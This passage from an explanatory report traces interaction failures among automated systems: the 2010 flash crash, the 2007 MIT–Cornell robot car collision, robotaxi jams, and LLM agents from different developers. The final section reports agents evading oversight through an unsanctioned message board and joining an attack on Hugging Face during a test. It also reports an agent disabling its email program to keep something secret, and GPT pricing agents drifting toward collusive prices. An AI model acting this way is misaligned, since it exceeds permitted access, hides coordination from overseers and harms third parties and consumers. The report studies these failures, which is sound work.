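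*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, allows a better comparison because it uses records of every E-mini transaction from 3 to 6 May 2010, including the account on each side. It sorts more than 15,000 accounts by how much they traded and how large a position they built up. Between 2:32 and the pause, accounts that sold and didn't buy back sold 33,944 more contracts than were bought by accounts that kept them. The fund's program sold about 35,000 in the same period. The two numbers measure somewhat different things, since other investors were also buying and selling, but the fund's sale was about as large as the entire shortfall in lasting purchases.

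CME Group's point about the rally is harder to answer. If more than half of the sale went through while prices rose, a sale of this size and speed was not enough by itself to cause a crash, though the crash that afternoon might not have happened without it. Kyle and Obizhaeva place it among several market falls associated with very large sales, including one in January 2008, when the French bank Société Générale was selling off billions of euros of futures accumulated by its rogue trader Jérôme Kerviel. The comparison makes the official account more plausible, but it can't show what would have happened in May 2010 if the fund had again spread its selling over five hours.

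#### The high-frequency traders

The public mainly suspected the high-frequency traders. Kirilenko and colleagues identified sixteen such accounts, the most active of those that bought and sold all day while keeping their positions small. These accounts made up about 34 per cent of trading volume in the three days before the crash. Over those days and the day of the crash, they never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500. Both groups normally bridged the gap between buyers and sellers, but their positions were far too small to absorb the fund's sale, and they did not expand them to meet it. Arbitrageurs and other short-term traders bought most of the rest.

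The researchers then asked whether the high-frequency traders had behaved unusually. They measured second by second how each group's holdings moved with the price, using the previous three days as a baseline. This relationship changed significantly for the market makers while the price was falling, but not for the high-frequency traders. A sudden change of strategy by the high-frequency traders is therefore one of the least likely of the causes under discussion.

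As part of their usual strategy, high-frequency traders often accepted the last few offers at a price just before that price disappeared. In the days before the crash, they made about 34 per cent of the sales in which the seller accepted an existing offer to buy, but 55 per cent of those in the last 100 contracts before the price dropped a step. After the step, their share fell to 15 per cent. A fast firm that does this sells before slower firms can change their offers, which leaves the slower firms with contracts that have just lost value. If this happens often enough, a slow market maker will want to keep fewer offers in the order book.

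In a 2014 draft of the same study, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues concluded from this pattern that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by taking the last offers to buy and selling off their own holdings when liquidity was running out. In the published version, they make the narrower claim that the pattern of trading did not change. They also warn that prices and holdings influence each other, so the measurements can't establish cause.

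The two versions are compatible, because a program can keep the same rule while its effect on others changes. In the days before the crash, buyers were bidding for about 500 contracts at the best price alone, and for more at lower prices. A sale of 2,000 contracts is routine in such a market. On 6 May, the high-frequency traders sold that many within a few minutes of a moment when the whole book contained bids for only about 1,000. The programs' makers could have tested them thoroughly on data from the preceding days and seen nothing wrong.

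#### The links between markets

Accounts of the crash disagree about the role of arbitrage. Chilton thought arbitrageurs had spread the disruption by carrying the selling from Chicago into other markets within minutes. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, suggest that a breakdown of arbitrage may have made the fall worse. As long as arbitrageurs buy futures and sell shares, a large seller of futures can in effect reach buyers in both markets. Once they stop, the seller can reach only buyers of futures, and the same sale pushes the price down much further.

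Both accounts could be right about different minutes of the crash. Arbitrage transmitted the first 3 per cent of the fall, and the link between the E-mini and SPY may have broken later, when prices moved too fast for traders to rely on the gap they saw between them. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive. If they are right, a link between markets that spreads a small disturbance may also keep it from growing into a large one, so cutting the link could make a crash worse.

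Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) found another possible weakness in the links. They examined the order book at millisecond intervals and noticed that reports of some SPY trades were reaching the market later and later. The delay began to grow almost as soon as the crash began. When it reached 90 seconds, the reporting system started labelling these trades as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Programs receiving old prices mixed with new ones may have had good reason to withdraw. But heavy trading may equally have caused the delay, and Aldrich and colleagues called their observations preliminary. The recovery also followed the exchange's five-second pause, so the timing alone can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the pause.

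#### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, the US Department of Justice and the CFTC accused Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London, of contributing to it by spoofing. A spoofer places orders that he intends to cancel, to give other traders a false impression of supply or demand. Sarao's program placed large offers to sell a few steps above the current price, and moved them whenever the price moved so that nobody was likely to accept them.

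This would be an unusual interaction failure, because the programs would have been reacting to a deliberately false signal. Many trading programs compare the offers to buy and sell in an order book, and a program that detects far more offers to sell than to buy may lower its own price or withdraw. The authorities estimated that Sarao's offers on 6 May made up between a fifth and almost a third of all visible offers to sell. Their experts calculated that such an imbalance had a significant effect on later prices, even when the offers were away from the best price.

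Aldrich and colleagues tested that claim on the full order book. They calculated the imbalance at each of the ten published price levels on a number of days and compared it with later price movements. In the hour before the crash, offers to sell had piled up deep in the book, as the charges described. But such deep imbalances had little or no relationship with later price movements, and any effect the researchers found was tiny. They concluded that Sarao's orders were probably not a necessary cause of the crash and that, even if they were, he could not have foreseen the result.

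Their test measures the average effect on sampled days, so it may not show what happened during a crash. They acknowledge that no one can now rule out that some programs looked for imbalances deep in the book and withdrew because of them, since outsiders don't have the programs' code. But other facts count against a large role for Sarao. He used the same methods on many other days without a crash, and he switched off the program at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home confinement in 2020. The plea settled that he had spoofed the market, which is much easier to establish than whether he helped to crash it.

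Yueshen, one of the two researchers who proposed the breakdown of arbitrage as an explanation, wrote in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, that the cause is still not understood. That is fair if it refers to which causes mattered most, but the sequence of events is much better established. The large sale met a market already short of buyers, the firms trading between buyers and sellers reached their limits and sold, and others then withdrew for their own reasons. Removing any one of these conditions might have prevented the crash, which is partly why every party could plausibly blame another.

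### Later flash crashes

The flash crash in European shares on 2 May 2022 began with one firm's error. A trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but mistakenly created one worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a program designed to sell it in portions over the day, which had sold $1.4 billion when the trader cancelled the order, according to the British regulators that fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024. Fewer people were trading because of a public holiday in Britain, and the main Swedish share index briefly fell by as much as 8 per cent. Other firms' reactions probably made the fall larger, but Citigroup could have prevented the crash on its own by checking its controls. European regulators responded by reviewing the checks that firms apply to automated orders before sending them, Bray reported in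 The TRADE, an industry magazine.

*From latent risk to market collapse* (Haynes, 2026) explains flash crashes with the Swiss cheese model from safety engineering, in which an accident happens when the holes in several layers of defence line up. The layers here are circuit breakers, controls on algorithms, monitoring of liquidity, regulation and human intervention. The model fits the Citigroup case well, because a mistaken order passed through checks that should have stopped it. It fits the 2010 crash less well, because many firms' automatic pauses worked as their owners intended but together removed the buyers that everyone else depended on.

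President Trump's threat of an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods triggered the crash in cryptocurrencies on 10 October 2025. What followed was largely an interaction between trading platforms' automatic rules. Many traders had bought with borrowed money, and a platform forcibly closes such a position when the trader's deposit no longer covers the possible loss. If a trader has borrowed nine dollars for every dollar of their own, a 10 per cent fall wipes out the deposit, and the forced sale usually comes slightly earlier. That sale pushes the price down, which can cause another trader's position to be closed. In about a day, platforms closed positions worth more than $19 billion.

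The gain of this loop is the amount of forced selling that a 1 per cent fall sets off, multiplied by the fall that each dollar of selling causes. No platform or market maker controls both factors. Suppose every 1 per cent fall forces sales of $200 million, and every $100 million of sales lowers the price by 0.4 per cent. The gain is then 0.8, and a 5 per cent fall caused by news grows to 25 per cent (5 ÷ (1 − 0.8)). If market makers withdraw half their offers to buy, each sale lowers the price twice as much and the gain rises to 1.6. The fall then continues until few borrowed positions remain or new buyers arrive.

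Part of the damage came from the design of Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, which used the prices in its own order book to value some of the assets customers had deposited. One of these, a token called USDe that is meant to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance while it stayed close to a dollar elsewhere. Customers who had used USDe as collateral lost positions they would have kept if Binance had used a broader measure of its price. Binance later paid compensation. A fault like this at one company can add forced sales to the wider market.

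Two other cases look more like pure interactions, mainly because investigators could not find a trigger large enough to explain them. On 15 October 2014, a rush of buyers met too few sellers, and the price of ten-year US government bonds rose sharply and fell back between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. The yield, which moves opposite to the price, dropped by 0.16 percentage points and recovered, which is extreme for such a large market. Weak retail figures had come out an hour earlier, but nothing new happened during those twelve minutes. Staff from five American agencies found no single cause. Offers in the order book had become scarcer beforehand, and during the event banks widened the gap between their buying and selling prices while high-speed trading firms continued to trade.

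The pound's fall on 7 October 2016 also had no obvious trigger. Shortly after midnight in London, when few people trade sterling, it fell by about 9 per cent against the dollar, then quickly recovered much of the loss. A committee of central bankers at the Bank for International Settlements blamed a combination of conditions, including a feedback loop in the options market. Banks that have sold insurance against a fall in the pound owe more as it falls, so they sell pounds to limit their losses, which pushes it down further. This hedging is prudent for each bank, but it becomes dangerous when many banks hedge in the same direction and there are few buyers.

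In 2026 Tobias Adrian, a senior economist then about to leave the International Monetary Fund, warned that trading firms' use of AI could lead to herd behaviour and flash crashes, according to *Flash Crash durch KI-Integration* (2026), a German financial news report. Such herding could work differently from the 2010 flash crash, when firms with different strategies responded to one another. If many firms relied on the same few models, their programs might all sell on the same signal without reacting to each other, much as Baidu's robotaxis stopped together in Wuhan.

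## Driverless cars that misread or block each other

On 3 November 2007, two driverless cars bumped into each other at walking pace on a disused air base in Victorville, California, during the Urban Challenge, a race organised by DARPA, the American defence department's research agency. Talos was a Land Rover converted at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Skynet was a Chevrolet Tahoe converted at Cornell University. Both cars suffered only scrapes and finished the race. Engineers from the two universities then compared the cars' software and records, so the collision is better understood than the 2010 crash, whose causes remain in dispute partly because outsiders have never seen the trading programs behind it. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) sets out what each car had sensed and decided.

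Eleven driverless cars shared the course with one another and with Ford Tauruses driven by people. Each driverless car had to cover 60 miles while obeying California's traffic code. DARPA staff in a chase car followed each one and could pause it or switch off its engine by radio.

Spectators saw Skynet reach an intersection, pull out about two car lengths, stop, back up, go forward and stop again. Talos came up from behind, passed Skynet's chase car on the left and drew level with Skynet as if to overtake. It then turned right across Skynet's path just as Skynet moved forward.

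### Why Skynet stopped, reversed and set off again

Skynet's planner drove only inside a polygon that it drew around the points on DARPA's map to represent the lane. The polygon's straight edges cut off much of the lane at a sharp bend. At this turn, concrete barriers on the right also took up a large part of the polygon, so the planner had little room. It recalculated the path ten times a second, and a small change in where the laser scanners placed a barrier could leave no permitted path. Skynet then braked, usually only for a moment. Errors in locating the barriers were more likely when Skynet drove close to them, because some of its lasers and radars gave more false readings within 1.5 metres of an object.

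A longer-lasting error began when the software assigned sensor readings to the wrong object, producing a phantom obstacle partway into the lane. The phantom disappeared after about two seconds, but its effect on the planner's limits lasted long enough for the planner to declare the lane blocked. That started a recovery routine, which ran ten times during the six-hour race. The routine backed the car up for another attempt, then relaxed the planner's limits in stages, first ignoring small obstacles and later the lane boundaries. The barriers still seemed to leave no way through. Cornell's programmers had ruled out a second reverse to stop the car shuttling back and forth for ever, so Skynet started a timer and waited.

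While Skynet waited, Talos was coming around on its left. By coincidence, another small change in the readings then made the path look clear, and Skynet drove forward. Skynet had stopped using the lane boundaries to limit its own movement, but its traffic software still used them to decide which cars mattered, so it ignored Talos, which was outside the lane polygon. The path-planning software also ignored Talos, which wasn't yet in front of Skynet.

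The lasers on Skynet's sides scanned vertically, so they measured another car's position poorly and could not measure its speed. Skynet began to track Talos as a moving object only one second before the impact. It lost track of Talos half a second later, when Talos was too close to sense properly, and never changed speed or direction.

### Why Talos turned across it

Talos should have been waiting in the queue. A bug in how it drew its map made the lane three metres too wide on the left, and Talos used the extra width to pass the chase car. Skynet backed into the spot Talos was heading for, and Talos stopped. Once Skynet moved forward again, Talos continued to the stop line, checked for traffic from the left, found none and set off.

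Talos's software sorted everything around it into fixed and moving obstacles, without trying to recognise cars. It counted an object as moving only above 3.0 metres per second, or about 11 kilometres an hour. Talos marked the road in front of a moving obstacle as closed and gave way. Skynet was doing about 1.5 metres per second, so Talos treated it as a cluster of fixed objects and did not yield. Talos also normally kept some distance in front of and behind obstacles in a lane, but not inside intersections, where the MIT team expected obstacles to be things like signposts and traffic islands.

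The team set the threshold so high because a wall can seem to move as a car drives past and different parts of it come into view. A lower threshold would have filled Talos's map with walls marked as moving. Earlier versions of the software had tried to recognise vehicles, but on a test drive in 2007, Talos briefly lost track of another car at an intersection, registered it as a new arrival and wrongly went ahead of it. The team dropped vehicle recognition as a result and adopted the design that later failed to register Skynet as a moving vehicle.

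Talos planned a path between Skynet on its right and the edge of the lane on its left, then steered right to line up with its lane on the main road. Its team had tuned it to get into lane quickly because of a qualifying test with heavy oncoming traffic, but the road at this intersection was one-way. If Skynet had stayed where it was, Talos would have got past.

About 0.55 seconds before the impact, Skynet's advance left Talos without a safe path. Talos was programmed to respond by braking as hard as possible while keeping the steering from its last usable path, which pointed it towards Skynet. It was moving at about 2 metres per second and had roughly a metre left before the collision. DARPA paused Talos 0.4 seconds before contact, too late to prevent it.

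### Two sets of assumptions

Fletcher and colleagues attributed the collision to "confounding assumptions across the two vehicle architectures". Talos's software treated anything slower than 3 metres per second as stationary, but Skynet was creeping forward below that speed. Skynet's software was designed on the assumption that relevant cars would be in its lane, and so didn't account for Talos, which was outside it. These assumptions work well enough for parked cars and orderly traffic.

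The two teams had also made opposite choices about the same sensor problem. Cornell's method sometimes detected obstacles that weren't there, while MIT's sometimes missed slow movement. Neither team could have learned from its own car how these errors would combine. A car that brakes for nonexistent obstacles tends to move in short, slow bursts, which MIT's Talos could miss.

The collision was an interaction failure because it took the behavior of both cars to cause it. Skynet had stuttered at that corner several times during the race without hitting anything, and Talos drove past fixed objects all day. Still, a better version of either car would have prevented the collision. Fletcher and colleagues list seven contributing factors, one of them a plain bug, and concede that neither car drove in a way a human driver would find sensible.

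Better vehicle recognition would have been hard to achieve at the time. When the researchers later ran a vehicle detector on Talos's recordings, it found Skynet and the chase car in only a fraction of the frames and reported other cars that didn't exist. Today's robotaxis recognize vehicles far better, but they still have to predict what a stopped car will do next, which no sensor can measure.

The study also lists six other incidents between robots in the same race:

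| Time into race | Robots | What happened | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 h | Skynet, XAV-250, Ben | Skynet moved into the oncoming lane to pass a queue, and the other two turned towards it | DARPA paused cars so that the others could get past |
| 1 h 30 min | Ben, Knight Rider | Ben was merging into a lane where DARPA had just paused Knight Rider | DARPA paused Ben |
| 2 h | Caroline, Talos | Caroline turned left across Talos's path | Talos made an emergency stop, and DARPA paused both |
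| 3 h | Caroline, Talos | Talos tried to squeeze past Caroline, which was creeping towards it | They collided, and Caroline left the race soon afterwards |
| 4 h | Odin, Talos | Odin stopped at an intersection, then both set off | Talos braked and swerved |
| 4 h 30 min | Skynet, Talos | The collision described above | Both continued |
| 5 h 20 min | Ben, Talos | Ben stopped at an intersection, then set off while Talos was turning across it | Ben stopped |

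Talos was involved in five of the seven incidents and misjudged a slow or stopped car in four of them. It decided whether to enter an intersection by estimating how long an approaching car would take to arrive. When Odin and Ben stopped, the estimate became infinite, and Talos drove in. The researchers had Talos's complete logs but relied partly on the race broadcast for other teams' cars, so the list may overrepresent incidents involving Talos.

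People at DARPA contributed to the near miss between Ben and Knight Rider. They paused Knight Rider because they expected Ben to drive past in the other lane, but Ben had already checked for space and begun to change lanes.

### How cautious cars get stuck

Talos was too confident that a slow car would stay where it was. If both cars are cautious, they may instead fail to get past each other. Suppose two cars meet head-on in a street where parked vehicles leave room for only one. Let *d* be the cost to either car of waiting a little longer, *C* the cost if both go, and *q* the chance that the other car goes. By going, a car saves *d* with probability 1 − *q* and loses *C* with probability *q*. Going is therefore worthwhile only if

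*q* < *d* ÷ (*C* + *d*)

If *C* is a thousand times *d*, a car should go only when it estimates a more than 99.9 per cent chance that the other will hold back. A stationary car might start at any moment, so neither car's estimate gets that high, and both wait. Waiting doesn't raise either estimate, so the cars are deadlocked even though each one's choice is reasonable given the information it has.

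Makers give their cars ways to get out of a standoff, such as a timer, a slow advance or a short reverse. Talos would look for a way round after ten seconds behind a stationary vehicle. But if two cars' timers run out at the same time, both cars start, detect a conflict and stop. Computer scientists call this livelock, in which the parties keep acting but make no progress.

How long a standoff between two cars lasts depends on how alike their decisions are. Suppose that in each round, each car independently advances with probability *p* and otherwise holds. The standoff ends only if exactly one car advances, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). If *p* is 0.5, this takes two rounds on average. If both cars nearly always hold (*p* = 0.05) or nearly always advance (*p* = 0.95), it takes between ten and eleven. If they run the same program and always make the same decision, the chance is zero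 whatever *p* is. Cars from different makers may therefore have an advantage, since a car that usually advances and one that usually holds can pass each other easily.

A third car can block the way out. The car in front can't advance until the middle car reverses, and the middle car can't reverse until the rear car does. The rear car may stay where it is, because its sensors detect only a stopped vehicle ahead.

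Human drivers usually settle such encounters with a look and a wave. Eye contact confirms that the other driver has seen you, and a wave means that they will wait. For the driver who is waved on, *q* in the inequality above falls almost to zero, so that driver goes. The driver who waved also knows that the other will probably move. A driverless car's movements are harder to interpret. If it creeps forward, it may be claiming the road or only trying to see round a parked van.

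In 2007, DARPA's own drivers had trouble predicting what the robot cars would do. They were unnerved that they couldn't make eye contact with the robots, so they watched the front wheels to tell where a car was about to go. When the robot Skynet was paused in the oncoming lane, one chase-car driver went up over the kerb to get round it. There was enough room to pass on the road, as the robot Ben did, but the driver evidently didn't want to rely on Skynet staying still. Fletcher and colleagues hoped that cars would one day send each other their planned movements by radio.

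### Street encounters between companies

In October 2026, Austin was the only city in the world where three companies ran robotaxi services at once, according to 凤凰网. Waymo had about 250 cars there, across 140 square miles. Zoox had arrived in March 2026 and mainly served a few central districts. In September, Tesla opened its service to the public with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals.

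In the standoff filmed that October, a Waymo and a Zoox met head-on between the rows of parked cars, and a Tesla Cybercab also got stuck. The reported behaviour is puzzling, because a Tesla that is willing to reverse ought to be able to let a Waymo that keeps advancing through. Perhaps the Tesla backed up, detected free road ahead and moved forward again before the others could pass, or perhaps it had too little space behind it. Different sensors could also have contributed, since Tesla's cars rely on cameras alone while Waymo and Zoox add radar and a laser-based system, as The Texas Tribune (2026) noted at the Cybercab's launch. The companies' logs could probably show what happened, but none of the three seems to have published any logs or a statement about the incident.

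The November jam that trapped a Cybercab between two Waymos is a clearer example of a car with no way out. The account comes from Chase Dowling, a passenger in the Cybercab, whose posts and photographs Alvarez reproduced. The Waymo behind probably did nothing wrong by pulling up to a stopped car, but it kept the Cybercab from backing up, which made the other Waymo's wrong turn harder to undo.

*Tesla Robotaxi and Waymo come head-to-head in Texas, see how they react* (Thompson, 2025) describes an earlier encounter in Austin in the summer of 2025, when a passenger in a Tesla robotaxi filmed it facing a Waymo head-on.

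In February 2026 another Tesla in Austin swerved away from a Waymo that had turned onto the road at a steep angle and appeared to cross the yellow centre line. Shaikh (2026), in *Tesla Driverless Robotaxi Avoids Collision With Waymo*, based the account on a video from a passenger, an influencer who posts as Tsla Chan and who praised the Tesla for reacting early. Waymo did not immediately respond to a request for comment. If the account is right, the Tesla made up for the Waymo's error. The outcome might have been worse if the Waymo had also corrected its course by steering towards the space the Tesla was moving into.

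The best-documented encounter was between a Waymo car and a delivery robot made by Serve Robotics, in West Hollywood on 27 December 2024. The robot crossed a street at night and reached the far kerb. It backed up a little to line itself up with the ramp, and when it started forward again, the Waymo hit it while turning right. TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024) describes the collision from a video, which did not establish whether the robot had crossed on red. Waymo's own account, filed under federal crash-reporting rules as NHTSA's *Report 30270-9560*, gives the car's speed as 4 miles an hour and states that the car had a green light and the robot was crossing against a steady red hand.

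That filing is Waymo's account, and the company benefits from reporting that the other side had a red light. But the filing records the speed and the state of the signals, which no one has done for the Austin jams. In the video, as in the Skynet case, a machine close to the kerb reversed briefly to correct its position, and the other vehicle's path was safe only if that machine stayed still.

Crash-reporting rules don't normally produce a record of a standoff without contact. The Austin cases became known because someone filmed them. People film jams far more readily than two robotaxis passing each other without trouble, so the videos can't show how often jams happen. Meetings between different companies' robotaxis are certainly becoming more common. Tesla had more than 1,000 robotaxis registered in Texas by late October 2026, as Alvarez noted, though not all were in Austin. If two companies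 each double their fleets on the same streets, chance meetings between their cars roughly quadruple, while each company's mileage only doubles.

### Jams within one fleet

Cars from the same maker can have these problems too. In August 2024, people living beside a Waymo parking lot in San Francisco woke to empty cars honking at one another, sometimes at four in the morning. Waymo had added a feature that honked to warn human drivers when they reversed too close. The cars in the lot constantly reversed near one another, and each time could set off another car's horn. The feature worked as intended, but it made no exception for other Waymos, which couldn't benefit from the warning. Waymo changed the software soon after the complaints became public.

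Waymos have also hit each other. In July 2025, one backed out of a parking space in Phoenix and stopped before pulling forward, and another Waymo collided with it at low speed, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-11424*. But a count of such contacts would overstate the problem, because better coordination between the cars would not have prevented all of them. In another case reported to NHTSA, a passenger opened the door of a moving Waymo as it passed a stopped one, and the door struck the stopped car's mirror.

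The three-Waymo standoff in San Francisco on 6 December 2025 began when two empty cars made "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn, according to a Waymo statement reported in KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*. InsideEVs' *Causing “Waymo” Problems Than Necessary!* noted that none of the three sounded a horn or tried to back up. It is sensible for a car to stop after a collision or behind a blocked road, but a resident trying to leave his garage had no way to move the stopped cars.

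Identical software can also produce the livelock described above. A clip in DM News' *Two Waymo Robotaxis Get Stuck Head-to-Head on San Francisco Side Street* shows two Waymos facing each other in a street with room for one, repeatedly edging forward without getting past. The uploader called it ten minutes of amusement. A viral video is weak evidence, but this behavior is what one would expect from two copies of a program making similar choices at similar times.

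#### The San Francisco blackout

A much larger jam followed two weeks after the December standoff, on 20 December 2025, when a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they usually did this without human help. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo (2025). In some cases, however, a car sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and waited for the answer.

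The cars affected one another because they shared that staff. Suppose the workers can answer 20 requests a minute and the cars send 24, so the backlog grows by four a minute. After ten minutes, a new request has 40 others ahead of it and waits two minutes. After half an hour, it waits six. With a fifth more requests than the staff can handle, a car waiting for a quick check can end up blocking an intersection. That delays other cars, some of which may ask for help themselves. If every delayed request led to half another request on average, the total number of requests would double (1 ÷ (1 − 0.5)).

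Waymo (2026) described the sequence of events in a filing to California's utilities regulator. Signals began to fail around noon, but requests did not rise well above normal until about 5 p.m. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they could not proceed without help. In more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, so someone had to move the car in at most about 64. Waymo cautioned that some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as congestion.

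SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight on the day of the blackout, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of them were recorded as involving more than one such car. Stalled Waymos blocked public transport vehicles in seven incidents and delayed one vehicle by 41 minutes. A disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. The agency thinks its list is a serious undercount because its staff were too busy to record everything. It also warns that the effects of the stranded cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

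In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith was struck by pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. He pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system, including its remote staff, treats each car as independent. A worker who answers requests in order of arrival may spend a minute releasing a car that is still stuck behind another Waymo. Smith also suspected that poor queue management had made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have. In its account, Waymo confirmed the backlog but didn't explain how it decided whom to help first.

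Like the simultaneous stop of Baidu's cars in Wuhan, the blackout incident was partly a common failure, because every car depended on the same service. The physical blocking was an interaction that added to it. Waymo could address both without anyone else's permission. It told the regulator that it now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests. These measures deal with power cuts, but other shortages can still immobilise a fleet. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymos ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco again over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026.

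The company also apologised for the blackout at a city hearing, where both sides agreed that it relied too much on firefighters and police to move its cars (SFCTA, *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*). If three companies' cars had been jammed together that evening, dispatchers would have had to call three hotlines, and no single company could have decided which car should move first.

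### The harm in proportion

No one is known to have been injured in the street encounters between different companies' robotaxis described here, and the largest operator, Waymo, has a good overall crash record. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that the cars had 64 crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police in about 50 million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the roughly 200 implied by the human rate. They also had 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries per mile.

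The comparison required judgement. Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report minor scrapes that most drivers would not, so the researchers decided which crashes a reasonable person would have reported, and kept only 22 per cent of the 736. A different standard would change the 68 per cent figure, but only a very different one would erase the gap. The results also varied by city. The crash rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

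Waymo reports an even more favourable result, cited by Alvarez, of 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries over 271 million miles. In January, before the institute's study appeared, Zipper (2026) considered the question unsettled in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* He has a good case on deaths, because the institute studied only 50 million miles. Americans die on the roads at a little over one per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have been expected to have fewer than one fatal crash over that distance.

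These figures are weak evidence of how cars from different makers interact. The institute's data end in 2024, before Tesla's and Zoox's robotaxi services in Austin began, so nearly all the vehicles Waymo's cars met there had human drivers. A fleet with an excellent record among human drivers could do worse among other driverless cars, or better if those cars are more predictable. Crash rates also leave out most of the harm described in this section, such as the delayed ambulance and the blocked buses. Nobody outside the companies can yet compare the three fleets in Austin, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

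## What happens when LLM agents from different developers interact

Two robotaxis can affect each other only through their position and movement, while LLM agents exchange text, which can carry an offer, a false claim or an instruction. LLM agents can also act in many more ways than a car or a pricing program. An agent that finds another agent has undone its work might change a file back, write to the other agent, lock it out of the computer or ask a person for help, and no developer can list all the possibilities in advance.

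Agents from rival companies may also run on the same model. A company that sells a shopping assistant often rents its language model from one of a few large developers, and its competitor may rent the same one. The two assistants then have different names and instructions but many of the same weaknesses, so they can make the same mistake at the same time without exchanging a message.

### Few real cases, many experiments

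As of early December 2026, there seems to be no well-documented public case in which LLM agents from different developers did serious harm by responding to each other. The evidence comes almost entirely from experiments. The best-known incident of 2026 with a large group of agents involved only one developer, OpenAI. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Agents used weaknesses that others had posted on the board, and no evidence has emerged that any tried to report or stop the attack, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

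The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that such interactions are safe. When two companies' agents misunderstand each other, each company holds half of the record and neither has much reason to publish it. Some interactions never happen because retailers, including Amazon, block outside shopping agents, as Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reports. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that real interactions between agents will soon increase and could come to outnumber those between people.

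*Agents of Chaos* describes eleven case studies in which researchers tried to provoke failures. Agents got stuck in loops, used computing resources without limit and passed libellous claims to one another. One agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email program to keep something confidential. In this kind of test, a single success is enough to prove that a weakness exists, so the cases don't show how common such failures are.

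### Agents that set prices

Researchers have studied pricing more closely than most other tasks. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put LLM agents into the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning programs. In that market, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. Each of the two firms used its own copy of GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models.

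A run lasted 300 periods. In each period, an agent received both firms' prices for the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written the period before. It then wrote new notes and set a price. It was instructed to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not mention cooperation or that the competitor was also a program, and the agents could not send each other messages.

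The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two versions of the instructions. The first version included a repeated instruction to do nothing to undermine profitability, and the second included a note that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions. Profits came close to a monopoly's with the first, and the average price with the second was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels.

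In February 2026 they repeated the first version with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72, and the agents captured about 43 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn. The Q-learning programs had captured about twice that share but took far longer to settle. At one price change every five minutes, 300 periods take only 25 hours, so the practical objection that such programs learn too slowly doesn't apply to LLM agents.

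To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an early period and replaced one agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price was 0.039 higher on average, or about 5 per cent of a monopoly's markup. Sentences in favour of undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount. The notes therefore influence the price only slightly, though the swap also erased whatever else the agent had recorded.

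The agents hardly punished price cuts. With the first version of the instructions, an agent typically followed a 10-cent cut by its competitor with a cut of about 1 cent in the next period. The estimates imply a total response of only about 2 cents, even if the competitor's lower price lasted. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments, but a threat this mild would hardly deter a seller who tested it. Perhaps the agents avoided undercutting because they predicted a price war, and so never tested how small it would be. When the researchers paired agents with different instructions, the agent whose instructions mentioned undercutting earned more than its competitor.

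A shopkeeper could not discover this by asking ChatGPT. When the researchers asked whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, the answer was no.

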